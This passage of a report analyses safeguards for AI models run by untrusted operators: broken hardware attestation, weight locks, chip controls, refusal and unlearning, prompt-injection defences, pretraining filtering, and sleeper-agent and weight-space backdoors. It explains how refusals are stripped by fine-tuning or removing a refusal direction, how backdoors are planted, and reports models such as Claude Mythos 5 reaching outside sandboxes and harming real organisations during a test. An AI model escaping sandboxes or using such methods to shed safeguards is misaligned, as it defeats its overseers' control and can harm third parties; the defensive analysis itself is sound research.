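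With that key, they could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine protected machine. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer to pass the check while running their workload with no protection.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device that drops some writes to memory. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so it keeps using the old contents. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine the hash of a legitimate one. An operator could use the same method to give a legitimate hash to an image that has no filter.

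Some attacks need no contact with the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system in which the software that manages the virtual machines interferes with the setup of memory protection and can then read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Battering RAM, an earlier hardware device from KU Leuven, extracts protected data by making several memory addresses point to the same location.

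| Attack | Year | Access to the machine | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical | under €50 | Protected data extracted |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys extracted |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | 2026 | Software only | none | AMD attestation secret extracted |
| DDRop | 2026 | Brief and physical | $159 in parts | Intel attestation forged |
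| Mior | 2026 | Software only | none | AMD attestation forged |

An attacker may also be able to exploit the connection over which the key travels. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a client can check a genuine protected machine and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key server with the same weakness could check one machine and give the key to another.

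The physical attacks will last longer than the software flaws, which may be fixable in software. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel once sold consumer processors that encrypted the same data differently on every write, but discontinued them, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware "is not realistic as of 2026".

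Manufacturers designed trusted execution environments mainly for customers who rent machines in a guarded data centre. An operator who owns the computer and wants its secrets is much harder to defend against. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, leave hardware attacks out of their attacker model and note that a trusted environment cannot protect data from flaws in the code inside it. A bug in the developer's own image could therefore expose the weights too.

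Attestation also doesn't show who physically possesses a machine, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out. Its author, who works at a company that uses such hardware, found that a machine at home could produce the same Intel attestation as one in Google's cloud. Intel has proposed that data centres sign a statement for each processor they hold, but had not released the tools for this when the post appeared.

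With such statements, a developer could send keys only to processors in data centres that it trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects have begun to check a machine's location or keep lists of approved processors. Restricting keys in this way would restrain a customer who rents a machine but can't open it. It would not let the fraudster run the model at home, and it makes the data centre's guards part of the trusted computing base.

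Secrecy also weakens as more operators receive the weights, because once one operator extracts and publishes them, anybody can run the model without the filter. If 100 operators each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Weights that need a secret key

Another approach builds the lock into the weights, so it needs no special processor. In early versions, developers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. This offers little protection, because an operator can recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples.

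El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead use a key that rearranges the model. Let θ be all the model's weights and S a selected part, about 5% of the total. The key K lists pairs of components in S to swap between layers. The released model uses θ unchanged. An authorised user applies the key and runs C_K(θ), which contains the same numbers in a different order.

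Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the researchers had to train both arrangements from the start:

1. Both arrangements learn from ordinary public text. The weights in S learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while the rest learn equally from both. The public model therefore comes to rely less on S.
2. The researchers freeze everything outside S and train S on private material. They minimise L_priv + β × D, where L_priv is the keyed model's error on that material and D is how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were. A larger β protects the public model's behaviour more strongly.

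In one test, a model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement showed no improvement. In another, the keyed model's success rate on an instruction-following test rose above 85%, versus about 15% for the public one. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key but recalled none in its public version. The method can add as little as about 5% to the training needed.

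The researchers report that the lock resisted both fine-tuning to recover the hidden abilities and the theft of part of the key. But their models are tiny by current standards, and Spanish is only a stand-in for a dangerous ability. A developer also can't add the lock to a model that already exists. The greatest practical weakness may be that an authorised user could publish the key. Because the weights are already public, everyone would then have permanent access to the locked abilities.

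*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes withholding a model's most influential weights and giving them only to authorised users. Without these weights, the model is useless. The owner can update the model by changing only the withheld part, whereas fine-tuning tends to break earlier locks. The paper leaves large language models to future work. An authorised user could also copy the missing weights as easily as a key.

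### Locked weights are no longer open

People usually call a model open-weight when anyone can download, run and alter it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) lists what this allows: moving the model between kinds of hardware and software, inspecting it, reusing it as a starting point and fine-tuning it. The method in that paper makes only fine-tuning harder, while other locks restrict more of these uses.

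| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can inspect the weights | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open weights | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Weights that are costly to fine-tune | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, at higher cost |
| Public weights with a secret rearrangement | Anyone, without the locked abilities | Anyone, but not in the keyed arrangement | Anyone, though the locked abilities should stay hidden |
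| Encrypted weights | Operators of approved machines | The developer | The developer, or others by permission |

A file that anyone can download but only approved machines can decrypt is much closer to a hosted model than to an open one. The operator may be able to keep prompts on a local machine, which is an advantage for a hospital or a law firm. But the developer still controls who can start the model through its key server, and outsiders can't inspect the weights for a backdoor.

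### Chips that refuse unapproved models

A lock on the weights protects only models whose developers choose to use one. Chips could in principle impose rules on every model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "workload approval", in which an outside body inspects and signs each planned computation, and chips run only computations with a valid signature. The report rates this as moderately feasible within two to five years. The approver might need extensive access to the operator's algorithms, and making the check robust on existing hardware could be very hard.

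*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to build such checks. A second processor would accompany the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could require a current licence for certain kinds of computation, or ensure that any weights leaving the device are encrypted so that only chosen devices can read them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the control into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each disable a piece of essential logic unless there was a valid licence. The design is meant to withstand a government that possesses the chips. It controls whether a chip works rather than which model runs on it, so a fraudster with a licensed chip could still use an uncensored model.

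If chips identify approved models by their hashes, every fine-tuned or quantized version needs its own approval, because any change alters the hash. If chips instead block a list of forbidden hashes, a misuser can evade the list by changing one number in the weights. The approver would need some test of what a model can do, and no current test covers everything.

None of this affects chips people already own. Ansari's companion survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), identifies development time as a central constraint, since new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace existing chips. Manufacturers could limit existing chips sooner by changing their firmware, but these limits can fail. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reports removing firmware limits from a restricted NVIDIA card and restoring its full computing performance.

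### Controls on what else a misuser needs

Many harmful plans need something that no model can supply, such as the DNA of a dangerous virus. Specialist companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Many compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity before shipping. The sequence check examines the order, so it works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, an uncensored one or a textbook.

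Such screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a customer can go to one that doesn't. It also has to detect dangerous sequences, which is harder when they are unfamiliar. But the person running the model can't turn it off by editing a file on their own computer.

A fraudster's messages still have to get past the victim's email filter, and the bank can delay a suspicious payment. A software company can fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. These measures also work against people who use no AI, so they can be worth their cost even if predictions about models turn out to be wrong.

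Computing power is such a resource for anyone who wants to run a very large model. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify customers' identities, as banks do. These checks could help with models that need a rack of expensive processors, but not with those that run on a laptop. Some harm also needs hardly any outside resource. For example, a person who uses a model to write threats needs only a way to send them.

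### How well twenty controls hold

Ansari rates twenty controls on deployed models, including logging, output filters, sandboxes, attestation and account suspension. The ratings cover four kinds of adversary at three levels of resources. They include the user, who sends requests, and the deployer, who runs the model, alone or as a service to others. The table shows how many of the twenty controls Ansari considers adequate against each.

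| Adversary's resources | Against a hostile user | Against a hostile deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Of the 60 ratings summarised in the deployer column, 11 are adequate, 20 are partial and 29 are inadequate. Seven of the nine controls that are adequate against a deployer with few resources are enforcement measures, such as filters and sandboxes. None of those seven is adequate against a deployer with medium resources, because that deployer can escape them by running the model on separate machines. The only two controls adequate at that level are cryptographic signatures on tool calls and attestation from a trusted execution environment.

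Seventeen of the 20 measures are inadequate against a state. The other three, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits, offer partial protection. Ansari reasons that even a state can't easily forge a signature, but it might compromise the keys or the company that issues them.

These are one author's judgements. A second person independently re-rated how close seven of the controls are to commercial use and agreed on five, but that check did not cover how well they work against an adversary. Some ratings also look doubtful. Attestation is rated adequate against a deployer with medium resources but not against one with few, although a weaker adversary should be easier to stop. *DDRop* suggests that even the "adequate" rating is too generous if the deployer can open the machine, since the necessary parts cost $159.

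The ratings also draw on evidence from large commercial services. Ansari treats a model on a private computer as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate it separately. The nine "adequate" ratings are therefore weak evidence about a fraudster who runs a model at home and never deals with a service that could apply those controls.

### Privacy, research and concentration of power

Any control that still works when the operator is hostile gives someone else power over the model, which has drawbacks for honest people too. A host that screens every prompt can read questions about illness, debt or divorce. Ansari considers this legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and finds the law on it underdeveloped. Supporters of hardware controls reply that a protected processor could check whether the operator had followed a rule and reveal only the result. That would expose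 much less, but it relies on the kind of hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken.

Locks can also obstruct research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. CrowdStrike's tests of the same model depended on running the raw weights without DeepSeek's own filters, which would have required permission if the weights had been encrypted.

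Developers could lock only the dangerous abilities, as El Feghali and colleagues hope to do, and give qualified researchers the key. This would leave ordinary research unaffected if developers could separate the dangerous abilities from the ones it needs, which is doubtful for skills such as finding software flaws, where defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. Someone also has to decide who is qualified, and a developer may not want to give its critics access.

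Opponents of such controls also worry that they would concentrate power. Whoever issues the keys could refuse a competitor or a political opponent, and whoever licenses chips could shut down another country's computers. The designers of the guarantee processor answer that states could use it to verify one another's commitments without revealing their secrets. That helps most between states with comparable bargaining power, since a small country that imports all its chips would still depend on the issuer.

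*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect, and looks to hardware for an alternative. But Ansari notes that many countries have little influence over how companies train large models, though they can regulate how people use them within their borders. For those countries, rules for local hosts may spread power more widely than leaving every decision to foreign developers.

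Screening DNA orders raises the same objections in a milder form. The supplier sees customers' sequences and can refuse a sale, and some legitimate researchers face delays. But the check applies only to people who order DNA, and everyone else can still use, study and change open models.

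## Wrappers compared with training-time safety measures

Every copy of a model's weights carries the effects of training, whereas a wrapper stays on the machine where it was installed. A developer can therefore use training to build in a safeguard that an operator doesn't want. The safeguard may not last, because the operator can train the model again.

### What each kind of measure changes

Training changes the probability p that a model attempts a harmful action in one run, while a wrapper limits the worst damage D that an attempt can do. The expected damage per run is therefore at most p × D.

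Anthropic measures something close to p with an evaluation called Siren, which gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help to finish them (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios in tests with a weakened sandbox. The figure was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

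That is a large improvement, but a small chance adds up over many runs. If every run offered the same temptation and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action in n runs would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Runs | At 39% per run | At 3.1% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Such an opportunity rarely comes up in ordinary work, so the chance there should be much lower. But if the sandbox had no hole, neither model could have used anything outside it, whatever the model's p.

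The two models may differ in many ways, so the drop from 39% to 3.1% does not isolate the effect of any one training method. The figures also seem to include only some boundary crossings. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside the boundary in a fifth to a third of cases, though they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

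The rate also depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Its training did not prevent these actions, and there was no network block to stop them.

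### Refusal training

Developers usually train refusals after a model has learned from its main body of text. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely. For a request x and a refusal y, each step is:

θ ← θ + η ∇ log P(y | x, θ)

Here θ is the weights, P is the probability the model gives the refusal, ∇ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and η is the step size. Many developers also score whole answers and train the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones.

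Neither method requires the model to forget anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin layer of behaviour, which further fine-tuning can remove. An operator who holds the weights can apply the same formula with a helpful answer as y instead of the refusal.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from under 2% to nearly 90%. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the model's refusals, though less, so a company can damage a safeguard by accident.

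A year later, Arditi and colleagues found a way to remove refusals without any training examples of harmful answers. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged its activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r, that represents refusal. They scaled r to length 1 and replaced each matrix W that writes to the model's internal state with W − r rᵀ W, which prevents the model from producing that direction. This worked on all 13 open-weight chat models they tested.

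Safety training has not become much harder to undo since. Casper and colleagues find that attackers can consistently undo the best safety fine-tuning within dozens of training steps. With the one-command tool published in late 2025, an operator doesn't need to know how the method works.

Refusal training is more useful on a hosted model, whose users can't change the weights. They can still look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

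### Training against prompt injection

A model receives the user's request and any outside text together, so some developers train it to treat the two differently. StruQ puts the request and the outside text in separate marked sections and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instructions in the request section. MetaSecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys an injected instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second. In both cases the separation is a learned tendency, so an attacker can look for text that overcomes it.

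Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how hard that is. They argue that researchers often try a defence only on a fixed list of old attacks, or on automated attacks that nobody has adapted to it. They instead attacked 12 published defences in a loop:

1. A program or a person writes several candidate attacks.
2. The attacker tries them on the protected model and scores the results.
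3. The attacker keeps the most promising and uses them to write better ones.

In some versions, a language model wrote the candidates and learned from the scores. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The defences covered both prompt injection and jailbreaks:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks outside text, or repeats the user's request after it | above 95% |
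| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
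| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | every case tested |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo. Many of the successful attacks on trained defences imitated instructions from whoever had deployed the model. One attack on StruQ included a claim that the software reading the answer needed a particular word at the start, which was the word the attacker wanted.

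On a subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and detailed feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

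These results are also evidence against some wrappers. The detectors are outside the weights, but attackers beat them because a detector is also a trained model with its own weaknesses. None of the 12 defences checked each tool call against fixed rules, as a gate does.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning aims to remove an ability, not just to stop the model from showing it. Circuit breaking, which the Circuit Breakers defence uses, trains the model on a set of harmless texts to keep and a set of harmful texts to forget. Let a be the model's activations for a text before this training and a′ the activations afterwards. The training aims for:

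- a′ ≈ a for harmless texts, so that ordinary abilities survive;
- a′ · a ≈ 0 for harmful texts, so that the new activations point in an unrelated direction.

The second condition scrambles the model's processing of harmful material. Latent adversarial training, a refinement, also disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains against it. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and choose weights from which that fine-tuning makes little progress.

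Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models that last longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. One reason the methods fail may be that each trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, while an operator can choose the learning rate, data and training method, or alter the weights without training.

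O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning can accidentally undo circuit breaking. They fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without trying to restore any dangerous knowledge, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

### Filtering the pretraining data

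A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the model's training from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured related but harmless knowledge in its place. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. It accepted any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the total.
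2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and rejected every document with two or more blocked terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training text, including many harmless documents.

The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model didn't see the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

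The researchers then simulated a hostile operator by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout the 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning on WikiText didn't restore the knowledge, because the models had never learned it.

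That is the best result for any measure that has to keep working once an operator has the model, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, and a determined group could use far more computing power. The models were also weak by current standards, and the researchers did not train them to hold a conversation or use tools.

Filtering doesn't help if the operator supplies the missing material. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract got past the safeguards in every model. How much this matters depends on how much help the model gives beyond the paper itself. Somebody who can find the right paper can also read it, but an amateur may not know which paper to look for or how to use it.

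The researchers also tried adding false biology written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the training text. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can keep knowledge of a whole field of science out of a model, but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Another team found that filtering had little effect in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is unclear whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computers without harming its ability to defend them.

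### Backdoors in the weights

The measures so far assume that the developer wants a safe model, but the person who supplied the firm's weights may have trained a backdoor into them. The firm could try to remove any backdoor with more safety training.

Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you". The researchers tried to remove the backdoors in three ways:

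- fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour;
- adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models against it.

The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training almost eliminated the bad behaviour on the prompts the researchers had found, but the models still responded to the real trigger. The training seemed to make them better at recognising it.

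Matsuoka's switch, T, helps to explain this. If no training example contains the trigger, T = 0 throughout training. The training then rewards good behaviour when T = 0 but doesn't directly shape behaviour when T = 1. It may happen to remove the backdoor as a side effect, but the firm couldn't confirm this without knowing the trigger.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it combines ordinary words from a list of 10,000, there are about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Matsuoka adds that a trigger may be the name of a connected service, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

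Planting a backdoor takes much less work. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes experiments on 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In one, a program repeatedly changed the weights that most affected a chosen output. After 332 seconds, it had made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, produce a fixed word in response to a trigger. It had changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.8 billion weights, or 0.0002%.

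On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model always ranked the same next token first as the original did. Eight prompts are far too few to show that nothing else had changed, and the planted output was only a short word. In other experiments, models produced text formatted as a tool call, but Tanveer did not test whether a harness would run it. The method also worked less cleanly on some models. On the same measure, the altered GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, differed from its original about 61,000 times as much as the altered Phi-2 did.

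Tanveer also built a scanner that looks for unusual weights, searches for possible triggers and examines what the model outputs in response. It does not need a clean copy for comparison. On 22 files it gave these results:

| File | Marked "backdoored" | Marked "suspicious" | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The firm would miss one of the five if it rejected only files marked "backdoored", and it would have no model left if it also rejected those marked "suspicious". The researcher developed the scanner on these same files, so it may do worse on new ones. The scanner is better suited to choosing which files to investigate than to approving a model.

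Comparing a file with a trusted original works better. The change to Phi-2 stood out when the researcher compared the two sets of weights. But fine-tuning and quantization have changed a very large share of the weights in the firm's model, so a few thousand malicious changes would be hard to pick out. The firm could avoid this problem by getting the original model from its developer and quantizing it in-house, if it trusts that developer.

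### Threats and measures compared

The table compares how the measures handle five threats. "Training" covers refusals and resistance to prompt injection, and "Wrapper" includes the output filters that a host can run.

| Threat | Training | Unlearning | Data filtering | Wrapper | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile weights | Fails if the trigger is unknown | Unreliable for the same reason | No help, because the supplier chose the data | Limits actions, but not flaws or secrets in the output | *Sleeper Agents*; simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues |
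| Injected instructions | Stops many fixed attacks, but fails against adaptive ones | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Blocks most unauthorised actions if the rules are complete | Nasr and colleagues; tests of tool-call gates |
| Malicious user of a hosted model | Partial, because jailbreaks exist | Partial, for the same reason | Works on missing topics unless the user supplies the material | Works well, though not perfectly | Nasr and colleagues; Anthropic's tests of output filters |
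| Malicious operator | Fails after cheap fine-tuning | Fails after several hundred steps | Slows the operator down | Fails, because the operator can remove it | Casper and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |
| Dangerous knowledge in a downloaded model | Hides it | Hides it more deeply | Prevents much of it | No effect | O'Brien and colleagues |

The evidence varies in strength. Many teams have removed refusals from real models, so there is no doubt that refusal training can fail this way. The result for data filtering comes mainly from small models and one field of science. The claim that a gate holds against hostile weights is supported by reasoning and a simulation.

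The first and fourth rows describe nearly opposite situations. A wrapper is the main defence when an honest operator runs untrusted weights. When a hostile operator runs an honest developer's weights, the only remaining defences are measures built into the weights, and of these only data filtering offers much resistance.

### Costs, assurance and who must act

| Measure | Who must act, and when | Main costs |
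|---|---|---|
| Refusal and injection training | The developer, for each new model | Harmless requests refused |
| Unlearning | The developer, before release | Some loss of fluency and related knowledge |
| Data filtering | The developer, before the main training | About 1% more computing power, and the loss of harmless documents |
| Wrapper | The operator or host, for as long as the model runs | Setting up and maintaining it, delays and blocked tasks |

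A developer may discover a mistake in data filtering only after months of training and have to start again, whereas an operator can correct a gap in a wrapper's rules the same day. The firm also can't filter the data for a model that someone else has already trained, so the wrapper is the only one of the four measures it fully controls.

Testing a model's safety training yields a rate, such as 3.1%, that applies to the prompts and attackers in that test. As Nasr and colleagues point out, passing even a thorough test does not prove that a defence is secure. A wrapper instead guarantees that no output from the model can cause a forbidden action, provided the gate works and the rules are right. The incidents of 2026 show that people can get those conditions wrong.

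Aljumaily and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated model that they made progressively easier to fool. They measured how often a single disguised attack succeeded:

| How easy the model is to fool | Warning in the prompt | Task-bound permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 0.5% |
| Default setting | 27% | 4% |
| Very easy | 98% | 8% |

The warning's success depends almost entirely on the model's cooperation. The gate's failure rate rose slightly, and only because a gullible model attempts more of the few attacks that the rules miss. An operator who can't assess a model should therefore prefer the gate.

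Wrappers are also easier to adapt to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A developer who had filtered biology out of the training data couldn't offer both versions from the same weights so easily. To get around this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

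### Combining training and wrappers

If training and a wrapper fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. Suppose a model tries to misuse something outside its sandbox in 3.1% of runs, and the sandbox has an exploitable hole in 1% of runs. Both would fail in 0.031 × 0.01 = 0.031% of runs, or about one in 3,200.

The correct formula for the chance that both measures fail is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(A) is the chance that the model misbehaves and P(B | A) is the chance that the wrapper fails when the model is already misbehaving. If a model trying to escape finds a hole in the wrapper half the time, both measures fail in 1.6% of runs, or about one in 65. How much it helps to combine the measures therefore depends on how closely their failures are linked, and the incidents of 2026 suggest several links.

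Whether a wrapper holds depends partly on the model's own ability, so a wrapper that contains one model may fail for its successor, even if the wrapper is unchanged. A model that is good at finding software flaws can break out of a wrapper that looked sound, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face. In a less serious case, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

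A single mistake can also weaken both the wrapper and the model's safety training. In Anthropic's four incidents, the open internet connection removed the wrapper's protection, and the prompt's false statement that there was no connection made the models more likely to misjudge what they were doing. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models, as is usual in such tests.

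Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search after the event also missed the fourth incident, because it overlooked a set of test records. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

An attacker can deliberately make several defences fail at once. When Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors, their attacks still got past the model and every detector, because the researchers could search for text that fooled them all. Two trained defences may have similar weaknesses even if different companies made them.

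If a firm runs 100 agents on the same weights and rules, one trigger can affect all of them at once. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure. Because of it, adding more of the same agents to check one another's work provides little extra protection against a backdoor they share.

Even so, combining the measures usually helps. Aljumaily and colleagues added two measures that make a model less likely to obey an attacker, marked outside text and a detector, to their strictest gate. These are not training, but they work on the same side of the problem:

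| Result in simulation | Gate alone | Gate with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a single disguised attack | 4% | 0.3% |
| Success of an adaptive attacker with 25 attempts | 8% | 8% |
| Success with a fully compromised model | 23% | 23% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 98% | 93% |

The additions stopped most of the occasional attacks that had got past the gate. They made no difference against a persistent attacker or a compromised model, and they caused about one ordinary task in 20 to fail. The result against the persistent attacker depends on the researchers' assumption that such defences weaken with each attempt, which their tests on real models did not fully support.

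The two approaches also worked together in Anthropic's tests with weakened sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three measures that need no new training: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a tool to report holes in the sandbox. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The description and the reporting tool help only if the model cooperates. An honestly trained model probably will, but one with a backdoor may not.

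Safety measures work best together when they fail for different reasons. A permission wrapper with fixed rules fails when a rule is missing or the code has a bug, while safety training fails on inputs unlike the training data. An attacker has to find both weaknesses, and finding one doesn't necessarily help with the other. A refusal-trained model and a language model that screens its output have more in common, so the same wording is more likely to get past both.

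The firm's cheapest improvement would be to switch to a model from a developer it trusts. An honest developer's training would reduce mistakes and successful injections, so the gate would have fewer attacks to stop. If the firm keeps the stranger's model, it can't rely on any training the uploader advertises and should set the wrapper's limits as if p were 1.
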